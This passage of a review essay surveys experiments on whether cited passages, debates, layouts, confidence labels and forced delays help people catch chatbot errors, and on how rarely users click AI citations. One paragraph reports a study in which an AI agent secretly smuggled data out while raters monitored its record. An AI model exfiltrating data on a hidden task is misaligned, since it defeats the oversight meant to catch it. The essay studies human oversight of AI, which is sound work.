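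Showing the passages beside the explanation did not solve the problem. People with both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they were apparently reading the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people with only the passages. Si and colleagues had only 16 people per group and could not rule out chance. However, Kim and colleagues also found that people with links caught fewer errors when they were given an explanation, and adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations had the same effect in the DeepMind study. Seeing a wrong conclusion seems to undo much of the benefit of the evidence, even for people who have read it.

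### The missing piece of evidence

Showing the passage an AI used helps readers judge its answer only if the passage contains the information they need. In an example from *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023), someone asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film that names her. The paragraph doesn't mention that Vikander is Swedish, so a reader who doesn't already know this has no reason to reject the answer.

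Goyal and colleagues had 95 crowd workers each judge ten answers, three of them wrong, to questions that could be settled only by combining two Wikipedia paragraphs. When people saw only the paragraph containing the correct answer, they agreed with 61% of the wrong answers. When they also saw the second paragraph, they agreed with 47%. Their agreement with right answers stayed at about 88%, so the extra paragraph helped them find errors without making them more likely to reject right answers.

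In another group, the second paragraph was sometimes on the right topic but didn't help answer the question. In those cases, people agreed with 60% of the wrong answers, about the same as with no second paragraph. They agreed with 74% of the right answers, compared with 93% when the paragraph was useful. So unhelpful evidence may fail to expose errors and also make people trust correct answers too little, perhaps because they expect a source to confirm a correct answer and become doubtful when it doesn't.

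People shown the useful paragraph still misjudged nearly half of the AI's errors, and they seemed more confident in their wrong judgments. Their average confidence in these judgments rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, but the increase missed the strict significance threshold that Goyal and colleagues had set. Highlighting the key sentences changed neither the number of errors people accepted nor their confidence.

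Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers showed participants long answers, told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and let them look for evidence online. They suspect that people who expect the AI to be right give more weight to evidence that agrees with it. This added confidence is a particular danger in overseers, who are less likely to ask for a second opinion once they have looked and feel certain.

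### Arguments with quotations

Another approach, called *debate*, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that each side will expose the other's mistakes, so that a judge can supervise systems that know more than the judge does. Whether debate helps seems to depend on what else the judge can consult.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), human writers stood in for the AI. The researchers hired them to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, and paid them a bonus whenever they persuaded a judge. Each argument came with up to three short quotations from the story. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers, which was enough time to look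 something up in the story but not to read it.

With the story alone, workers were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the quotations, which linked to their place in the story, raised accuracy to 72–74%. When workers saw the arguments as well, accuracy was 68–72%, so the arguments either added nothing or took away some of the quotations' benefit. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

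The arguments may have failed because neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a second experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments with their own quotations. They picked the 16 best judges from a trial and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the counter-arguments too. These small declines could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

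Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a much better result with similar stories. Their debaters were AI systems, and the judges could not see the story. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time, judges were right 78% of the time.

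Much of the 28-point gain could come from the quotations rather than the arguments, because the judges without a debate had no evidence of any kind. Khan and colleagues separated the two in a test with AI judges, which were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. They kept the arguments for their human judges because this format was more natural for people to read. They say their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence, since otherwise the side with the wrong answer could make up a story.

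Verifying a quotation proves only that the words are in the source. Each debater still chose which words to show, and the most common reason for a wrong decision was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. But each debater also had a reason to supply what the other left out. A single adviser has no opponent to do this, which may be why the judges' accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with one. In tests with AI judges, making the single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

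Results from later experiments with human judges are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. Among people who read a debate, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from one side made no clear difference. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people, and more than 40% of that group were still wrong after the debate.

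By contrast, when Recchia and colleagues gave people GPT-4's arguments for both answers before letting them question the model, accuracy improved only on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, with no overall gain. Similarly, when Si and colleagues showed explanations for and against a claim, people made fewer errors where ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong but more where it was right. In the DeepMind study, where raters could search the web, showing them two opposing outputs didn't help.

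Arguments have therefore helped most when judges had no other access to the facts. Judges who could read the story or search for themselves gained little or nothing. A company that can show its raters the source probably gains little from staging a debate. The case for debate is stronger when the evidence is too long or too technical for raters to use, but none of these experiments used such evidence.

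### How far the results extend

Even in the most favourable comparison, evidence-only assistance raised individual raters' accuracy by about six points, on the 15% of sentences where the AI was least confident. That is a small gain for an assistant that searches the web and selects quotations for every sentence. It would not make a poor rater reliable, but it could still be useful for training data, where a developer may reuse each rating many times.

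The claims in these tasks were also unusually easy to support with quotations. A typical sentence in the DeepMind study was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which raters can check against a couple of lines from a reputable website. Raters may also have to judge a long report, a piece of software or an AI agent's actions, which they can't settle with a quotation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

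On harder tasks, the answer key may be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a record of an AI agent's work on which assisted raters seemed to have relied too much on an AI's verdict of "suspicious". When the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had smuggled data out, as the AI had reported. The label apparently recorded whether the agent had succeeded in its hidden task, not whether it had behaved suspiciously. The scoring had therefore counted the raters as overreliant for accepting a correct verdict.

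Most of the participants were crowd workers, and experts might be harder to mislead. But in the icing experiment, professional pilots also made worse decisions when an automated aid gave them inaccurate information.

The raters in the DeepMind study had a tutorial, a comprehension quiz and an hourly wage for checking sentences, so they had more reason to read the evidence than the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most of whom never opened a link. A consumer chatbot that copied the evidence-only design would also have to withhold the answer the user asked for. It would be close to a search engine with better-chosen quotations, and many people use a chatbot because they don't want to read through search results.

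## Experiments on layout, highlighting and forced checking

Researchers have tried to make a chatbot's evidence easier to use, or to make people think before they accept its answer, while still giving them the answer. They have kept sources permanently in view, linked single phrases to the passages behind them, labelled answers with the AI's confidence, and made people wait. Most of these designs change how people behave, but it is less clear whether they help people reject wrong answers, partly because several of the experiments did not count wrong answers.

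### Four layouts for the same sources

In the essay experiment by He and Liu, participants asked a chatbot about a policy issue, such as universal health care. Every answer contained small badges that opened the source when clicked. All four layouts included the same details about each source, but only the footer and the sidebar displayed them automatically.

Sidebar users pointed at source cards 33 times and hover-card users 6 times, but this gap overstates how much better the sidebar was at drawing people to sources. Hover-card users opened a card by pointing at a badge, which they did about 17 times, while sidebar users pointed at badges only 8 times. Counting badges and cards together, the totals are 41 for the sidebar and 23 for the hover card. Even these totals are hard to compare, because pointing at a badge in the hover-card layout brings up new information, whereas pointing at a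 sidebar card adds nothing to what is already on the screen.

People opened full sources less than once per question in every layout, although the chatbot showed each person about 26 citations in total. They averaged 4.5 openings with the collapsible list, 2.6 with the sidebar, 2.2 with the footer and 1.2 with hover cards. Total reading time followed the same order, from 69 seconds with the collapsible list down to 23 seconds with hover cards. Each opening therefore averaged 15 to 20 seconds, which is enough time to find a sentence but not to read an article.

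He and Liu suggest that deliberately expanding the list commits people to reading. A simpler explanation is that people with the collapsible list clicked a badge to find out what the source was, because the page didn't show it. The other layouts showed a title and a snippet, which may have been enough to answer that question. If so, the opening rate partly measures how little the page shows about its sources, and a company that chose its layout by click rate would pick the one that shows the least.

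Trust ratings did not clearly differ between the layouts. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can add friction without losing users' trust. But with just over 90 people per layout, the experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found for links.

### The sidebar and the number of citations

A language model graded the essays on six skills, such as combining several sources and avoiding logical fallacies. From the coefficients that He and Liu published, the sidebar's overall score compared with the collapsible list was:

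sidebar score − collapsible score = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations shown

The two layouts do equally well at 18 citations per conversation, or roughly four per answer. This assumes that He and Liu entered the raw number of citations into their model, which they do not state but which fits their reading of −0.36 as the sidebar's disadvantage when citations are few. If they had measured citations as a difference from the average, the −0.36 would apply to a typical conversation instead. Because the published 0.02 is rounded, the unrounded figure could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which puts the point where the layouts are equal between 14 and 24 citations. The average of 26 is above that range, so the sidebar probably helped a little in a typical conversation and did harm in those with few citations.

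He and Liu randomly assigned the layout but not the number of citations, which depended on what people asked and how long they kept asking. People who received more citations may already have been more thorough.

The essays averaged only about 125 words, and the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers. The scores measured how well people used the sources in an argument, not whether they noticed when a source did not support a claim. An essay that combined its sources skilfully could therefore earn a high score even if it repeated a false claim from the chatbot.

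### Links from a phrase to its passage

With a source card, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) removed this step by placing an AI-written summary next to the original document and highlighting the matching passage when the reader pointed at a phrase in the summary. A phrase the AI invented should either have no link or lead to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, a summary told a patient that her doctor had requested tests to monitor her blood pressure. The link led to a line in her medical record that described her hypertension as stable, with treatment to continue as before.

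Twenty people answered questions about medical notes of around 300 words, with the links for half of the questions. GPT-4 had made real errors in some of the summaries, and the researchers wrote the questions so that people had to notice the error to answer correctly. People gave 28 right answers out of 40 with the links and five out of 40 without them. The links also cut the average time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Without the links, people were about as confident in their answers, although most of those answers were wrong.

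The improvement is large, but the questions directed people to the part of the summary that contained the error. A patient reading at home would have to decide which phrase to doubt, or check them all. When participants read their own medical notes at the end of the session, three went through every link, and two used links in both directions, largely to check the summary. Others used the links to understand the note or find their way around it.

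An AI also made the links, in a separate step after writing the summary. Doctors judged 129 of 159 links completely correct and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link can make an unrelated passage seem to support the summary, and that easy navigation may discourage people from reading the whole document.

The design also gives readers some help in finding omissions, which ordinary citations cannot reveal. Holding down a key highlights every passage in the source that the summary covers, so the passages the summary left out stay unhighlighted. In the earlier example of a missing drug allergy, a doctor could look through the unhighlighted text instead of rereading everything. The experiment did not measure whether people notice more omissions this way.

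### Links from numbers to data

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which the AI links values to their source as it writes. Wherever the AI needs a value from a table, it writes a placeholder such as "visitor.city", and ordinary software fills in "Portland". This prevents the AI from miscopying the value and lets a reader point at it to see where it came from. The AI can still pick the wrong entry or write something false around the right one.

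Sixty people judged whether short reports of basketball games agreed with the official statistics. With the links, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding errors.

The way the researchers created the errors may explain this. They replaced one placeholder with another whose value was slightly different. The link would then lead to an entry containing exactly the number in the text, so a reader who compared only the numbers would miss the error. The only clue would be the entry's label, such as "assists" where the text was about rebounds.

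The participants also earned a bonus for correct answers, so they may have checked every number even without links. For people like that, links save effort without changing the result. In the theory section's example, a two-minute check was worthwhile only for errors that would waste more than 80 minutes. Making the check 20% faster lowers that threshold to 64 minutes, which would prompt a few more checks but have little effect on readers who rarely think about checking.

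### Showing support and contradiction

When an answer draws on many scientific papers, one source may support a claim that another contradicts. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) extended linked passages to such answers. A reader clicks on a sentence to see its separate claims, then chooses a claim to see how many excerpts support or contradict it. From there, the reader can open the excerpts and the page of the paper that contains each one. If an excerpt only cites another study, the reader can often expand it to see what that study reported.

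Fifteen students who were used to reading research spent ten minutes examining one claim with this display and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that answered questions about the papers. Afterwards they rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who did not know which system they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.0 after the display and 2.9 after the chatbot. The students also recognised more of the evidence after using the display (51% against 17% after the chatbot), but the researchers had picked the test items from the display, which biased that comparison in its favour.

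With the new display, the students opened excerpts in the original papers a median of 20 times, or once every 30 seconds. He and Liu's participants, who were writing essays, opened between one and five sources on average in a whole session. The display may account for some of this difference, but the tasks also differed, since the students only had to examine the evidence for a single claim.

In this display, an AI also decides which excerpts support the claim and writes an explanation of each. The researchers found its classifications of support and contradiction largely accurate, but did not test how a wrong label affects readers. Raters in the DeepMind study did worse when a wrong verdict came with good quotations, and labelling a contradicting passage "support" could mislead readers in the same way. Readers who mostly look for confirmation may also gain less from the display. All 15 students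 used the filter for direct support, but only seven used the one for contradictions.

### Lower trust, same editing

A similar display had much less effect in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026). PaperTrail splits a chatbot's answer into claims and matches them to claims in a set of research papers. Cards in one colour show points the answer included from the papers, and red cards show relevant points it left out. A bar shows the share of relevant claims the answer covered. For comparison, an ordinary version let people click on part of an answer to see the original passage.

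The participants, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with the ordinary version. They could question the chatbot as they worked. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary version, but they changed the drafts by about the same amount. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

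More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit. The researchers had suggested 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained of clutter, including one whose laptop screen showed only a line or two of text at a time. The software in the *Attribution Gradients* experiment was also too slow to run on demand, so its researchers had prepared the evidence in advance.

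Another possible explanation is that PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, while participants were editing a separate draft. Someone who learned that the chatbot had left out an important finding still had to work out whether the draft had left it out too. A warning beside the faulty sentence in the draft might have led to more corrections.

The lack of change in editing does not necessarily mean PaperTrail failed. The measure counts altered words, so rewriting a sound paragraph affects it far more than correcting one crucial number. The researchers did not count how many errors people removed, and they cannot say whether the lower level of trust was closer to the level the AI warranted. They also excluded 12 people who had completed the study, some because they had rushed and others because the slow system had kept them from using the information. Including them might have made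 PaperTrail's results look worse.

### Confidence labels and highlighted words

Labels can also indicate how much to doubt a chatbot's answer. Warren and colleagues tested several such labels in the screenshot experiment from *When Should I Trust This?* The answers concerned a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some had a label giving high or low confidence, either directly underneath or in a separate bubble. Others had a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the label did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

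Among people who saw some form of confidence information, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount, so an uninformative label influenced people as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects are small, and answers with low confidence still scored above the middle of the scale.

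The different kinds of label had almost the same effect on trust, and the small differences disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, because people then no longer needed a label. Chatbot users often aren't told whether an answer is right, so the first impression matters more in practice than it did in the experiment. People trusted the medical answers less whatever the label, and the researchers think labels may have less influence on such questions, which are the ones where people most want to know the AI's confidence. Participants saw only a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the experiment cannot show whether labels change how much people check.

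The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A label meant to guide checking could therefore lead people to skip it. Several wanted to see the sources behind the label, and they favoured excerpts because these made checking easier.

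Highlighting can direct attention more precisely than a label on the whole answer. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) in which colouring parts of an answer according to their factual accuracy made checking easier and raised trust. In another, by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), highlighting the uncertain parts made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Both results are consistent with readers treating the highlighting as a partial judgement of whether the answer is right. Readers who do this depend on the software to mark the right words, and have less reason to check anything it leaves unmarked.

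### Making people think first

The designs so far leave readers free to ignore the evidence, but cognitive forcing takes away some of that freedom. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. They argue that people rarely analyse each suggestion from an AI and instead form a general view of its competence, and that even an explanation they haven't read carefully can make that view more favourable.

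In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, sometimes wrongly. In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The researchers compared these with three forms of forcing:

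- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary versions, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on questions where they would have done better without an AI. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. This limits He and Liu's idea of a safe zone for friction, because readers can ignore a sidebar but not a 30-second wait.

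Forcing helped people more if they scored high on *need for cognition*, a measure of how motivated someone is to make a mental effort. The people who benefited most were therefore probably those who needed the least encouragement to think. Buçinca and colleagues think designers should look for this inequality, since an average improvement can hide it.

The delay also applies to every answer, including the right ones. Suppose 5% of an AI's answers are wrong and a 30-second wait raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. People would wait 100 times, or 50 minutes in total, for each extra error they catch. That may be worthwhile for a hospital but not for someone looking up a museum's opening date, and a consumer could switch to a faster chatbot.

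Making people think also doesn't necessarily make them check. In the meal experiment, the evidence was a photograph already on the screen, so anyone who paused could look at it. If the evidence is in an unopened document, a reader may spend the same 30 seconds rereading the question or looking at their phone.

Forcing has produced mixed results with language models. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that withholding a model's direct answer can reduce overreliance, but it often takes more time and does not reliably improve appropriate reliance. They describe PaperTrail as a form of cognitive forcing, although participants could apparently submit a draft without looking at any of the cards. They argue that people will work around a design that is too burdensome and will not change their behavior if it is too light.

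### Looking, speed and better decisions

These experiments measured different outcomes, and a gain in one column of the table below says little about the others.

| Design | More looking? | Faster checking? | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidebar | More pointing at sources, but fewer openings than with the collapsible list | Not measured | Better essays only when citations were many; errors not counted |
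| *Traceable Text* | Not measured | Yes, by 38% on questions about faulty summaries | Yes, when a question led people to the error |
| SymGen | Not measured | Yes, by 20% | No more errors found |
| *Attribution Gradients* | Frequent opening of sources | Not measured | Better rewritten claims; false claims caught not counted |
| PaperTrail | No clear change in clicks | Not measured | Lower trust, no clear change in editing |
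| Confidence labels | Not measured | Not measured | Ratings followed the label even when it was uninformative |
| Cognitive forcing | Not measured | No, slower by design in the wait version | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted |

Which design is useful depends on where people currently fail. An employee who must compare every number with a table would benefit from SymGen even if they found no extra errors with it, because taking 20% less time per report lets them check 25% more reports in a day. The same links don't help a reader who never points at them. That reader may notice a source that is always visible, but could still skim it and accept the claim.

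People who look at the evidence but miss the contradiction, as 11 students did in the life-support experiment, need different help. *Traceable Text* puts the two statements side by side, which should make a mismatch easier to see, but the reader still has to choose the right phrase. Asking readers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer might help more, because they could then check the points where the two differ. This wouldn't work for the many people who turn to a chatbot because they don't know enough to form a judgment.

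## Click records and surveys from products in use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and usually paid people to answer them. When people use products to answer their own questions, the records rarely show whether the AI's answer was wrong, so researchers can measure how often people open the evidence but not how often they detect errors.

### Searches with the AI summary hidden

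The best recent records come from a randomised trial by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who searched Google on a desktop computer, and recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February. For 374 of them, a browser extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

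Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search when they could see the Overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of these searches with the Overview visible and 54% with it hidden. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the Overviews caused the difference.

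Without an Overview, people often have to open a page to get an answer, so the extra clicks were not necessarily checks. But whatever their reason for opening a page, they then see the source's own words, while people with an Overview more often see only the AI's account. Overviews therefore make people less likely to see the evidence itself, even though they link to it.

People who saw no Overviews reported being just as satisfied with Google and finding information just as easily as people who saw them. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Agarwal and Sen also found no clear difference in how long the two groups stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left within ten seconds. That result gives no sign that people who clicked despite an Overview were mostly checking one fact and leaving.

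The remaining 295 people had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They made even fewer outside clicks than the group with normal pages, 0.36 per search compared with 0.52. Many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is less reliable.

### Clicks on the citations themselves

The trial's main figures count clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page. In an article on their revised results, Agarwal and Sen write that links inside the Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That works out to about three citation clicks per 100 searches with an Overview if they mean clicks on pages with an Overview, or about ten if they mean clicks from all searches.

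An earlier study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), found a lower rate. It used browsing records from March 2025 for 900 US adults who had agreed to be tracked, covering 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches had an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after pages with a summary (26%) than after pages without one (16%).

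The researchers had to reconstruct some of this by rerunning the searches in April and comparing the links they found with the page each person had visited next. They counted only the first three sources in each summary, so they would have put a click on a fourth in another category. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click in the summary. PPC Land reports that Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". But even if the researchers missed two-thirds of the clicks on citations, the true rate would be only 3%.

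Summaries also tend to appear on certain kinds of searches, such as long questions, which could explain some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results. In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and found that people still clicked less when there was a summary. They make no causal claim, but the trial has since found an effect in the same direction.

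When so few people open the links, even a slight reassuring effect on everyone else matters. Suppose one reader in 100 opens a source and becomes 50 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer. The links would still do net harm if they made each of the other 99 just over half a percentage point less likely to reject it. It is unclear whether links have this effect, since people who ignored Theta's links did slightly better than people who had none.

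### A newspaper and an encyclopedia

Readers opened many more sources in an experiment on The Washington Post's website, analysed in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In October and November 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers who used its search box to two groups. One group saw an ordinary list of articles, and the other saw the list with an AI answer above it, which cited up to five of the newspaper's articles.

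Readers with AI answers opened a cited article after 14.3% of their searches and an article from the ordinary list after 32.1%. The AI answers therefore reduced the share of searches that led straight to an article to 46.4%, compared with 52.9% for readers without them. But readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often and opened slightly more articles each (1.84 against 1.75).

The 14.3% is a generous count because it includes articles that readers opened from the ordinary list, if an AI answer had cited them earlier in the session. The figure probably differs from Google's mainly because these people had gone to a newspaper's website to read its articles. Many of them may have opened a cited article because it looked interesting, not to check the answer.

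People also rarely click on sources outside AI products. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference link in 0.29% of page views, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile devices. Over the four weeks, 93% of the cited links received no clicks.

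Pew's 1% is higher, but this doesn't show that people check AI summaries more carefully. An Overview is short and can have its links beside it, whereas Wikipedia's references are usually at the bottom of a long page. Wikipedia readers were also more likely to click references on short, low-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues think these readers were looking for information the article lacked, which is different from checking what it says.

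Low click rates may do less harm on Wikipedia than for a chatbot answer that only one person sees. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, and anyone who finds a mistake can correct it for later readers, so a few people checking can be enough. Despite the low rate, readers clicked reference links more than 14 million times in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people use the site.

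So readers were ignoring references long before AI answers existed. But people searching the web used to visit a source to get their answer, and now they often don't need to.

### What people say they do

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a survey of UK adults by the polling firm Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figures were 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The survey measured stated intentions rather than actual clicks, and it covered only links to media sites. The AOP also has an interest in showing that AI companies send its members few readers.

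About a third of people saw no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third saw no need if they completely distrusted it. Someone who distrusts a source has little reason to check a claim against it. The people most likely to click are therefore those in between, who doubt enough to want a check but still think the source could settle the question.

Almost 40% of people who used AI Mode daily finished their search inside it, compared with about a quarter of those who used it monthly. Reeves takes this as evidence that habitual use causes people to stop clicking, but the difference may also arise because people who are easily satisfied with AI answers are more likely to become daily users.

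The survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette.

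Nobody has published click records for the same people, but the 42% looks too high. If "often" means at least half the time and everyone asked equally many questions, these people alone would click after at least 21% of all answers. Readers of The Washington Post, who were presumably also interested in news, opened a cited article after 14% of searches. The Reuters Institute itself warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better.

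Survey results also vary on how often people check AI output in general. About three-quarters of respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they check it at least sometimes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. These results could all be true if many people check occasionally but few do so regularly. Whether a company finds that most of its users check could therefore depend on how it asks.

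### Why the rates cannot be ranked

A 2025 usability study shows how much the choice of denominator matters. For Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, marketing writer Kevin Indig and researcher Eric van Buskirk recorded 69 people thinking aloud as they searched Google. The researchers set eight tasks, six of which produced an AI Overview, so the study did not observe everyday use. The report says that 19% of participants clicked a citation on phones, while people on desktop computers did so "just 7.4% of the time".

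The phone and desktop figures appear to be shares of people, while Pew's 1% appears to be a share of occasions. Goodwin's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reports the phone and desktop figures that way, and the participant counts fit this, since 8 of the 42 phone users is 19% and 2 of the 27 desktop users is 7.4%. So ten people probably clicked a citation. If each did so once, they clicked one in about 2.4% of the 414 Overviews that the tasks were meant to produce, which is much closer to Pew's 1%.

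A click rate per viewing can also be converted into a rate per person. If someone sees 50 Overviews in a month and has a 1% chance of clicking a citation each time, the chance of at least one click is about 39%. From the same records, a company could advertise that nearly 40% of its users consult the sources, and a critic could reply that users ignore them 99% of the time.

The 12% click rate that Ouyang and Narechania recorded among students is also hard to interpret. It was for ChatGPT and was the highest for any of the nine chatbots. Students also hovered over ChatGPT's references most, at a rate of about 22%. Ouyang and Narechania do not specify in the main text whether the 12% is a share of answers or of references. If it is a share of answers, students clicked on a reference in about one answer in eight. If it is a share of references, they clicked more than once per answer on average,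 since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. The students were also asked to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to look at the references than most people have.

| Source | What counts | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicking through to any outside website | 28% | Searches with an AI Overview |
| Pew Research Center | Going next to one of the summary's first three sources | 1% | Visits to pages with a summary |
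| Lee and colleagues | Opening an article that the AI had cited | 14.3% | Searches by readers offered AI answers |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Clicking a reference link | 0.29% | Wikipedia page views |
| Growth Memo | Clicking a citation during the tasks | 19% on phones, 7.4% on desktops | People, probably in both cases |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | Up to about 12% | Answers or references |
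| Reeves | Saying they would click a media link | 26% | ChatGPT users |
| Press Gazette | Saying they always or often click through | 42% | People who use chatbots for news |

Similar measures of the same product can differ widely. In the trial, people clicked through to an outside website after 28% of searches with an Overview, compared with about 9% in Pew's study (the sum of its 1% and 8%). The trial included only desktop users with an active browsing history and counted every click that followed a search. Pew counted only the next page, and counted each return to a results page as a new visit. The threefold gap between the studies is larger than the effect of the Overview in either one. A comparison within one study, such as clicks with and without a summary, is therefore much more informative than a comparison between studies.

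### What a click does and does not measure

Click counts leave out several ways of checking an answer without clicking. Readers can reject a wrong answer because they already know the subject, or because they see a headline further down the page that contradicts it, as the analyst asking about Hulk Hogan did.

On desktop computers, Wikipedia readers most often used a reference by holding the cursor over the footnote number until a preview appeared. The preview usually includes the source's title and publisher, which can show that the source exists and looks suitable, but not whether it supports the claim.

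People can also check by looking elsewhere. In the Washington Post experiment, readers with AI answers followed 21.6% of their searches with another search, without opening an article in between, compared with 10.4% for readers without AI answers. The click records don't show whether the second search was meant to check the answer against another one, reword a question the AI had failed to answer, or ask a new question.

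Participants in the usability study gave their reasons aloud. In 38% of the sessions with an Overview, they opened a second ordinary result to reassure themselves. A count of clicks on citations would miss these checks. But people who have to explain their decisions while being recorded may check more than usual, as they seemed to do in the video calls with ChatGPT.

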